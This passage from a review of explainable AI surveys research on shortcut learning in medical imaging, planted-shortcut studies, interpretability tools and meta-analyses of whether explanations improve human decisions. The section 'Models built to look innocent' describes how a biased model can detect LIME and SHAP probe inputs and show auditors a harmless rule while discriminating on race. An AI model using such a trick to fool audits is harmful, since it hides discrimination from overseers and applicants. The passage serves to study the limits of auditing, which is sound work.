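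Shortcuts can also make a model perform worse at other hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained more networks on sets of 20,000 patients in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When almost all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 at Indiana.

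To find out how a network could recognise a hospital, the researchers trained another network solely to identify where an X-ray came from. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Heat maps showed that it used a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But most regions of the image were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering the token would not have solved the problem. The maps also explained the hospital detector rather than the pneumonia network, so they showed only which clues the pneumonia network could have used.

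The researchers found some clues without any explanation method. A network could tell perfectly whether an image came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards. When they looked at the images, the researchers realised that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

Explanations contributed more in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). Many early COVID-19 detectors learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources, such as the style of their labels, then separated sick from healthy patients perfectly. Janizek explains in an article by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that a system can then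 learn to recognise the datasets instead of the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues built detectors in the same way, and investigated them in three steps:

1. They tested the detectors on X-rays from other hospitals, where half the predictive performance disappeared.
2. They used saliency maps to look for the reason. The maps often highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. A second method, which altered negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones and vice versa, also changed the markers and edges.
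3. They checked these suspicions by editing images. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of an image made the detectors more likely to predict COVID-19.

The outside test showed that something was wrong, the explanations suggested what it might be, and the edits confirmed it. The maps alone would have been weak evidence because they also highlighted the lungs, where real signs of disease would appear.

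DeGrave and colleagues argue that hospitals should not rely on outside tests alone, because some shortcuts work in several places. Their detectors used the patient's position in the image, which differed between positive and negative cases in both of their datasets, so shortcuts may also explain part of the performance that survived the outside test. Zech and colleagues point out that doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a network may learn to detect the drain. Such a network could pass tests at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

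### Planted shortcuts

DeGrave and colleagues already had good reason to suspect a shortcut. Finding one that nobody suspects is harder. Researchers can test whether explanations help with this by planting a shortcut in the training data, because they then know what a good explanation should reveal.

Researchers first have to check that the model uses the shortcut. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained models on recordings in which a sound usually came with a particular background, such as birds with wind. Four of the five pairings produced models that relied on the background to recognise some sounds, but pairing dogs with clocks had no significant effect.

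In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one version of the hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every image of a child before puberty, and in other versions they added stripes or blurred the background. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut only if adding it to other images changed the prediction to the category paired with it more than 85% of the time.

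The researchers tested saliency maps, scores for how much a model relies on a user-chosen concept, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. Saliency maps and concept scores could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for. Neither worked well for the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

The maps also produced false alarms. The table shows how closely a common kind of saliency map matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match.

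| Task | Model that relied on the tag | Model that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Assessing knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Recognising dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore learn little about whether the model used it. For dog breeds, the maps matched the tag slightly better when the model did not use it.

If the engineer inspects only images without a tag, the maps cannot highlight the tag. At best, they might look odd in some other way. On hand X-rays without the tag, the maps from flawed and sound models differed considerably, with a similarity of 0.37. But the engineer normally has only one model, so she has no sound version to compare it with.

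Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median answer, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
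|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Even without a warning, people who saw saliency maps or concept scores were less willing to recommend the flawed model than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two equally. That is a little encouraging, but Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked without a warning, because no unwarned group's median answer was a rejection. A median of 3 means people were undecided, and a hospital might well go ahead with a model on that basis. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the flawed model.

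*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal an unknown shortcut, and reports that some may. The measure compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut, so it can show that an explanation contains evidence of the shortcut, but not that an engineer with only one model would notice it.

### Explanations or outside data

These results support testing a model on outside data, as Ghassemi and colleagues recommend. Such a test does not require anyone to guess the shortcut or interpret a map, and it measures the size of the problem, which a highlighted marker does not. It is often easy to run as well, since a hospital only needs past cases whose diagnoses it knows.

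The hospital still needs enough of those cases. Only 39 of Indiana's 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia, so the network's true AUC there could plausibly have been from 0.745 to 0.885. A hospital that wants to know how a model will do on a new disease may have no suitable records.

Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network separates positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular set of COVID-19 X-rays, but none in three sets compiled by medical professionals. Like a warned user, however, the method finds only shortcuts somebody thought to look for.

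Outside tests are therefore better than explanations for finding out whether a model fails in a new place. Explanations are most valuable for faults that these tests cannot detect, either because the same shortcut works at every hospital or because using the model would change how doctors treat patients. The asthma rule is an example of the second kind, but people found it because they could read the rule itself, and post hoc explanations have a much weaker record.

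### Models built to look innocent

Post hoc explanations are even weaker when the developer wants to hide something. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how to build a biased model that looks harmless in explanations from both methods. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered copies of a person's data, and many of these copies don't resemble any real person. A copy might combine one applicant's age with another's length of employment and describe a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

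A dishonest bank could train a detector to recognise these altered copies. Its system would then use race to decide real applications and an innocent rule, such as one based on income, to decide the copies. The explanation would show the innocent rule, which the system never applies to real people. Comparing outcomes across races would still reveal the discrimination.

A similar mismatch can arise without any intent to deceive. *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations* (2021) notes that several explanations can match a model equally well on one set of data but disagree on other data. For example, if the high earners in a bank's records are the same people as the homeowners, "approves high earners" and "approves homeowners" fit the model's decisions equally well, but they give opposite predictions for a high earner who rents. So an explanation may itself fail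 to transfer, and testing it on the original data won't reveal this.

### Whether transparent models transfer better

The evidence so far does not show that simple models are more robust, even though they have less capacity to pick up obscure patterns. In the pneumonia project, the rule-based model and the logistic regression learned the same dangerous pattern about asthma that the researchers expected in the neural networks, and so did the later transparent model.

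DeGrave and colleagues tested the idea by training a smaller neural network and a logistic regression to detect COVID-19. Both lost as much performance on outside data as the large network. This suggests that a simpler model gives little protection when the training data offer an easy shortcut. The experiment is not quite a test of transparency, though, because the logistic regression used 1,024 features that another neural network had extracted from the images, and nobody could say what most of them meant.

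Transparent models let people find and remove a shortcut, at least when the features have clear meanings. A doctor can question a graph labelled "asthma" but not a weight on one of those 1,024 features.

### Tools that read a network's internal features

Researchers have also tried to predict failures from what happens inside a neural network. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks down the network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept people recognise.

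In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features make it easier to detect concepts inside a language model, including under difficult conditions such as scarce data and inputs that differ from the training data. Adding sparse autoencoders to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results. Simple methods also did about as well at finding misleading correlations in the data, a use for which the autoencoders had at first seemed promising.

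Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They changed the wording or format of questions, then tried to predict whether a language model's answers were right. In one task, the model had to judge whether an item's price fell between two limits. Earlier research had located the part of the model's internal activity that represents this comparison.

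For each new question, Huang and colleagues copied that part into the model while it worked on old questions it had answered correctly. If its answers to the old questions changed as they should, the model had probably made the new comparison properly, so the researchers predicted that its answer to the new question was right. The simple alternative was the model's confidence, the probability it gave its own answer. The table shows one change for each of their five tasks. Here AUC is the chance that a method scores a right answer higher than a wrong one.

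| Task and change | AUC of best confidence score | AUC of internal method |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a price range, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Answering exam questions, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.860 |

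The internal method outperformed every other method tested on eight of the ten changes. It worked best on tasks whose internal mechanism researchers already understood. Its advantage was small for exam questions, which cover many subjects and have no single known mechanism. On unaltered exam questions, confidence did slightly better. A company would need to know how its model performs a task before it could use the method, and nobody knows this for most real tasks.

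Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* whether a network's internal activity on familiar data reveals which rule it will follow on new data. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets as correct, like "(())", or incorrect, like "(()". A network could learn to check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or that the brackets were properly nested, and both rules gave the right answers on the training data. The rules disagree only about strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order.

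The researchers looked at each network's attention patterns, which record how much weight the network gives to each part of the input. Networks that gave distinctive weight to the places where the nesting broke down usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. A similar pattern predicted how 79 other networks turned English statements into questions.

The patterns did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. Disabling them made some networks follow the nesting rule less often and others more often. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). An engineer who tested an internal mechanism only on familiar data could therefore wrongly conclude that it hardly matters.

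This differs from Huang and colleagues' finding that causal features are the most reliable predictors, but the studies set different tasks. Huang and colleagues predicted whether individual answers were right, whereas Li and colleagues compared many networks to predict which rule each would follow. A feature that doesn't cause the behaviour can be enough for the second task, just as a doctor can recognise measles from a rash that doesn't cause the disease.

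Anyone who knew that the order of the brackets might matter could also replace Li and colleagues' method with a very simple test, giving each network a few strings like "))((" to see which rule it followed. Reading the internal activity would be more useful when nobody knows which new inputs to try, but then researchers may not know which patterns to look for either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that useful patterns are harder to identify in real-world tasks, where the possible rules are not known in advance. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise describes detecting such failures as a significant challenge for current methods.

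## Informativeness: what an explanation adds to a prediction

A loan officer can learn from a model's test results that it is right 90% of the time, but not whether to believe its prediction about the applicant in front of her. Lipton illustrates the problem with a PhD student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser just names a conference, the advice may be good, but the student can't combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. For example, if she has heard that the conference recently changed its topics, she can't tell whether the adviser took this into account.

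The adviser could give her more information about any of three things:

- **The model.** "I send all my students there" tells her how the adviser arrives at recommendations.
- **The case.** "Your best result is hidden in the appendix" points out something in her paper that she may have overlooked.
- **The domain.** "That conference rarely accepts purely theoretical papers" will also help her with later papers.

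AI explanations provide different kinds of information. A feature attribution describes the model, a highlighted line in a medical record draws attention to a fact about the patient, and a set of similar past patients with known outcomes provides information about the disease. Lipton notes that similar cases can inform a doctor even if they don't show how the model works internally.

### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing new

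Most methods compute an explanation from the case and the model's output, so it contains nothing that was not already in those two. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this observation into a theorem. Let X be the features of a case, Ŷ the model's output and Z the explanation, which is a function of X and Ŷ. The argument is:

1. An ideal reasoner sees X and Ŷ, and knows how likely each answer is for every combination of the two.
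2. Given X and Ŷ, only one explanation is possible.
3. Seeing it therefore can't change her beliefs: P(answer | X, Ŷ, Z) = P(answer | X, Ŷ).
4. Her best decision and her expected score stay the same.

The prediction is redundant too if she sees every feature the model uses.

The first step makes a strong assumption. For a loan, the ideal reasoner would have to know the chance of repayment for every possible application, and a bank with that knowledge would not need a model. She knows too much to have any use for an explanation. Chen and colleagues' alien, who knew no human language, could not use one either, because it knew too little about the task.

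Real people are somewhere in between. Anyone who reads the number 8,051 has all the information needed to work out that it is not prime, but most people still learn something from seeing that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation might help such people. A doctor may not be able to absorb a 200-page medical record, and an explanation that picks out one test result gives her a clearer view of the patient. Another doctor may have sound beliefs but no time to work out the best decision, so she can use the explanation to judge whether to accept the model's output, for example by checking whether the explanation highlights the features she would expect. This second use is risky because a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong answer.

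The theorem does not cover explanations that bring in outside information, such as a passage from a medical guideline. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures how well a language model's justifications help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and finds that improving the justifications requires outside information suited to the subject.

### Putting a value on an explanation

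Guo and colleagues value an explanation by how much it could improve a particular decision. They describe the decision in four parts, here for a doctor considering a biopsy:

- The **state** is the unknown fact, which is whether the patient has the disease.
- The **signals** are what the doctor sees: the patient's X-ray, the model's prediction and perhaps an explanation.
- The **actions** are to order the biopsy or not.
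- The **payoffs** score each action in each state. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while doing nothing scores 0.5.

With these payoffs, the doctor should order a biopsy whenever the chance of disease is above 50%. The best achievable score with signals V is

R(V) = average over all v of [the highest expected payoff of any action, given v].

R(∅) is the best score someone can get if they see no signals and treat every patient alike. R(X) − R(∅) is the most that anyone could gain by using the information in each case, so it limits how much explanations can help.

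Guo and colleagues calculated this limit from hospital records and chest X-rays, using blood tests to determine which patients had heart disease. The limit was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the score without signals. They also calculated how much an ideal reasoner could gain from the explanation alone. The gain was larger from similar past cases than from LIME or SHAP, but every kind of explanation fell far short of the limit, so a doctor would still have had to get most of the information from the X-ray.

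The limit on how much an explanation can help depends only on the task, so it is the same for good and bad explanations. It is still worth calculating before an experiment, because no explanation can make much difference if treating everybody alike scores nearly as well as making perfect use of the information about each case.

To find out what people already know, researchers next collect decisions made without explanations, which Guo and colleagues call Aᴴ, and treat them as a signal. R(Aᴴ and Z) − R(Aᴴ) is then what the explanation adds to the information in those decisions. Finally, researchers run an experiment to measure how much people's scores change when they see the explanation.

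The method is harder to apply to images or text, because no two X-rays are identical. An ideal reasoner could memorise the answer to each one and appear perfect, so Guo and colleagues group similar cases together. The limit then depends on the grouping, and people who see the original images might exceed it. The limit must also account for anything the doctor knows that the model does not, such as how ill the patient looks.

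### An example with a warning flag

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Its explanations flag a suspicious feature in 20 of the questions. The AI gets 8 of those 20 right (40%) and 72 of the other 80 (90%).

Someone who sees only the AI's answers and the flags should reverse all 20 flagged answers. She then gets 12 of them right instead of 8, which raises her total from 80 to 84. The explanation can therefore improve her accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. She may gain less in practice. For example, if she reversed a random half of the flagged answers, she would expect to get 82 right in total.

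The table compares this with a second AI, which is right in 60% of flagged cases and 85% of the others. The last row is for a person who is right 70% of the time on her own, whose mistakes are independent of the AI's, and who uses her own answer whenever she sees a flag.

| Right answers out of 100 | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 80 | 80 |
| Reverse the flagged answers | 84 | 76 |
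| Use own answer in flagged cases | 86 | 82 |

The second AI's flag is informative because it lowers the chance that the AI is right from 80% to 60%. It doesn't help somebody with no other evidence, since flagged answers are still more likely right than wrong and she should follow them anyway. A person with knowledge of her own can use the flag to gain 2 points.

The payoffs also matter, so the same explanation from the same AI can be useless for one decision and useful for another. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and she can refer a question to an infallible expert for a score of 0.75. Without flags, she should never refer, because following the AI scores 0.80 on average. With the second AI's flags, she should refer the flagged questions, which raises her average to 0.83.

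### Fake reviews and product reviews

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, people did this poorly, and their decisions contained only about a fifth of the information available. Explanations could therefore add a lot, and accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with highlighted words and by 8 with similar reviews.

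But accuracy also rose by 7 points when the highlights were on random words. The estimates for random and real highlights overlap (3 to 10 points and 7 to 13), so much of the benefit may not have come from the content of the explanations. The AI was far better than people at this task, and any highlighting may have encouraged them to follow it. The explanations improved people's accuracy, but this is much easier to achieve than complementary performance.

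In the second experiment, which used data from Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. People can usually tell by reading the review, and the explanations added almost no information beyond what their own decisions already reflected. The effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points, and even explanations written by experts made no difference. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure, which is plausible, but they made the calculation after the results were known.

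They recommend testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what those people lack. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) took a similar approach, introducing a version of SHAP that shows how each feature affects the value the AI's prediction adds to a person's own judgement. In an online experiment, adding this to an ordinary SHAP explanation improved people's decisions more than SHAP alone did.

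### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people decide only when they let people verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI predicts that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must accept the prediction, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall.

Even an inaccurate AI can be useful if its explanations let people check its answers. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 10% of the time, but its explanations let people see at once whether it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts the AI's right answers and solves the rest herself. Her expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%.

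Few explanations let a person check whether the AI's answer is correct. A quotation from a reliable encyclopaedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighting the cheerful phrases in a film review does not establish that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible. A flawed explanation doesn't show that the answer is wrong, since the AI may be right for a bad reason, and the person still has to find the answer herself. When an AI predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody can check the answer at the time, however good the explanation.

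How much an explanation helps also depends on the question. If the AI must say which of three exits is nearest, drawing the path to one of them does little to show that the answer is right. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

Fok and Weld tested their account against 29 published results. In the five where they judged that explanations let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were available. A fairer test would have other people classify the explanations without knowing the results.

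On this view, faithfulness hardly matters for a decision about a single case. If the path leads out of the maze, it makes no difference whether the AI found the exit that way. Fok and Weld restrict the claim to such decisions, and accept that faithful explanations may help engineers repair a model or users learn its limits.

Guo and colleagues reject the claim that explanations must be verifiable. They argue that an explanation can also help by correlating with the right answer, or by helping people make better use of what they see. The warning flag is an example that supports their view, because it doesn't prove that any particular answer is wrong, yet reversing the first AI's flagged answers raises accuracy from 80% to 84%. Fok and Weld allow that explanations sometimes help by exposing a serious flaw, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Their account is therefore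 better read as a description of what usually succeeds than as a strict requirement.

### The cost of checking

Even when people can verify an answer, they may not think it worth the effort. Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 50 cents. A check that always catches and corrects the mistake is worth 10 cents on average. If a right answer earns only 1 cent, the check is worth a fifth of a cent, and it makes sense to skip it. Checking is also worth less as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong one time in 100 and a right answer earns 50 cents, the check is worth half a cent.

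Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this reasoning in five experiments with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, usually right 80% of the time, suggested an exit and, in some groups, showed the path to it. When the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

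In small and medium mazes, showing the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In large mazes, which took much more effort to solve, it reduced this over-reliance. With written directions such as "left, up, right", which were harder to follow than a drawn path, people over-relied on the AI about as much as they did with no explanation.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants followed the AI's wrong answers.

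These results suggest that over-reliance is partly a sensible response to tedious work. They may also explain why explanations failed in many earlier experiments, where reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. But few real explanations reveal errors as clearly as those in the maze tasks, where the path was always correct when the AI was right and always visibly broken when it was wrong.

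Studies of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as searching the web, show that making checks faster doesn't always improve decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. *HANSEL* (2026) gave people interactive evidence for an agent's answers. They checked the answers more efficiently, and their accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 75.0% without the evidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. Saving time is still worthwhile if accuracy does not fall.

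### Evidence or rationales

If the goal is verification, showing people the evidence should help more than giving them a fluent argument. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this. People checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, and about 30% of the facts were wrong. They saw the full article, three relevant passages from it, or a language model's explanation of the answer.

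The passages made checking faster, and people were about as accurate as when they read the full article. The explanations also saved time, but people who saw them missed more errors. The comparison put explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers had instructed the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Some of the explanations identified the error anyway. Explanations might have worked better if the model had been instructed to assess each answer impartially.

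Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a similar difference at Google DeepMind. People checked sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, with help from an AI that searched the web. The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. When it judged only the sentences it was confident about and people judged the other 280 of 1,918, accuracy was 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when those people also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations.

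This evidence helped people when the AI was right and did not mislead them when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people rely on the AI too much. But as people got better at the task with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and some of the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants saw eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false, and was wrong about half of them. Participants decided whether to use its verdict or do more research. Everyone could open the evidence, and only the explanations differed between groups. One group saw a rationale for the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty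 as a percentage.

| | No explanation | Rationale for the verdict | Explanation of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. This is roughly what we would expect from the theorem about ideal reasoners, since the explanations only restated and interpreted documents that participants could read themselves. Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Those with explanations opened fewer documents, apparently without becoming worse at spotting wrong verdicts, so the explanations may have saved them some reading.

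Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. But the results fit the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people clicked on links to sources only 10% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, the documents opened beside the claim, and 64% of participants read both documents for every claim. The task may also have encouraged this, since it was explicitly about checking facts.

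### Quiz experts and their AI teammates

For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced and motivated players formed teams with 16 AI systems. On bonus questions, each team first agreed on an answer, then saw two AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores before giving a final answer.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI teammate and 81.7% for the final answers. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have scored only 77.6%, so the teams clearly achieved complementary performance.

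Explanations seem to have played a small part. When teams revised their answers, the researchers attributed 54.8% of the decisions to agreement between AIs, 35.0% to the players' own knowledge, and only 4.4% to explanations. Quiz players can often recognise an answer they could not recall, so they may have been able to check an answer without an explanation. They also learned about their teammates, and over the tournament teams became much better at choosing the right one when the AIs disagreed.

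Agreement from an AI could also mislead teams. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

Gor and colleagues then examined 57 features of the explanations to see which predicted a right answer and which predicted that players would choose it. The best predictors of a right answer included whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question and had coherent reasoning. Players responded more to surface features, such as quotation marks and words that matched the question. The only feature among the top six on both lists was whether the explanation was based on evidence from the question.

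Teams were also 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues. In one case, players dropped an answer that one AI supported with 95% confidence and correctly switched to another AI's answer, given with 80% confidence, because they trusted its citation more. These results favour explanations that people can check against the question. But Gor and colleagues did not vary the explanations at random, and an AI may be more likely to cite specific clues when its answer is right.

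## Pooled evidence on whether explanations improve decisions

Experiments on explanations often produce different results, partly because they use different tasks and participants and partly by chance. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate the average effect. On average, people make better decisions with an AI that explains its advice than with no AI, but the explanations add very little to the improvement from the advice alone.

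### Why the comparison group matters

A hospital considering an AI with explanations should compare doctors using the system with doctors working alone to learn whether the whole system helps them. It needs an AI-only condition, in which doctors see the AI's advice without an explanation but still make the decisions, to learn whether the explanations are worth including. It should compare doctors and AI working together with whichever does better alone to learn whether they should work together.

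*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which explanations improved people's performance. In all eight, the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In one of them, people judged hotel reviews correctly 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When an AI is this much more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to follow it more often will improve their scores.

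Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 paid online crowd workers and kept about 100 in each group after screening. Participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 law school admissions questions. The AI classified 84% of the reviews correctly. Participants who judged reviews earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

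Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words LIME identified as most influential. Participants who saw these highlights judged 88% of the beer reviews correctly. The table compares this accuracy with each baseline.

| Baseline | Accuracy | People with explanations (88%) did |
|---|---|---|
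| People alone | 82% | 6 points better |
| AI alone | 84% | 4 points better |
| People with the AI's answer and confidence | 89% | 1 point worse |

The one-point difference could easily be due to chance. People and AI together achieved complementary performance, but did just as well without explanations. In a study without the condition where people had AI help but no explanations, the whole six-point improvement could have seemed to come from the explanations.

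Explaining the AI's answer on the beer reviews and law questions made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this loss of accuracy by also explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then followed its low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. People who doubted the AI still had to find the right answer themselves to benefit.

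Participants' opinions would have suggested a different conclusion. Among people judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw expert-written versions of these adaptive explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

### How much explanations add to advice

Experiments measure performance in different ways, so meta-analyses convert their results to a common scale, the standardised mean difference:

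standardised mean difference = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the beer-review experiment, people who saw explanations scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than people working alone, but about 0.2 lower than people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

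Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to pool such results, but found only nine suitable articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.59. Compared with people given advice without explanations, they did better by only 0.07, which was not significant. The likely effect of adding explanations in a new experiment ranged from a sizeable harm (−0.59) to a sizeable benefit (0.74).

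A larger meta-analysis, Haag's (2026) *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, reached a similar result. It combined 27 articles in which participants made decisions that had right and wrong answers. Each experiment used separate groups of people for the conditions it compared, so earlier practice without explanations could not improve anyone's performance with them.

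| People with explained advice compared with | Participants | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with unexplained advice | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

To see how small 0.09 is, imagine picking one person at random from each group. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that the person with explanations has the higher score is

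Φ(d ÷ √2),

where d is the standardised mean difference and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For d = 0.09, the chance is about 52.5%, barely better than a coin toss. For d = 0.52, it is about 64%. Put differently, if people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations add about one more right answer in every 100 decisions.

An effect this small also helps explain why single experiments disagree. By a standard calculation, an experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 100 in each group, the chance is about 10%, so most experiments of that size would miss the effect even if explanations always helped by this amount.

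Counting favourable studies can make explanations look much more helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 23 of 34 studies found positive effects on diagnostic performance. But the count ignores the size of each effect, and many of the studies compared clinicians' accuracy before and after receiving help. Where that help included the AI's diagnosis as well as an explanation, the improvement may have come entirely from the diagnosis.

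### Weaker studies and larger effects

The figure of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear methods of assigning people to groups, excluding participants after the experiment began, and selective reporting. Of the 33 studies in the 27 articles, 17 had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

Explanations improved performance over unexplained advice by 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The improvement in the low-risk studies was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the average improvement fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

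This pattern suggests that poor methods inflated some results, but four high-risk studies are too few to be sure. Haag found no such pattern in the comparison with people who had no help, where the low-risk studies reported a larger effect than the others. Haag was also fairly generous with the "low" rating, giving it to studies whose only weakness was the lack of a plan published in advance.

No kind of explanation did significantly better than another. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for feature attributions was significantly above zero. The estimate for counterfactuals is especially imprecise, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.21, so the true effect could be a modest benefit or a modest harm.

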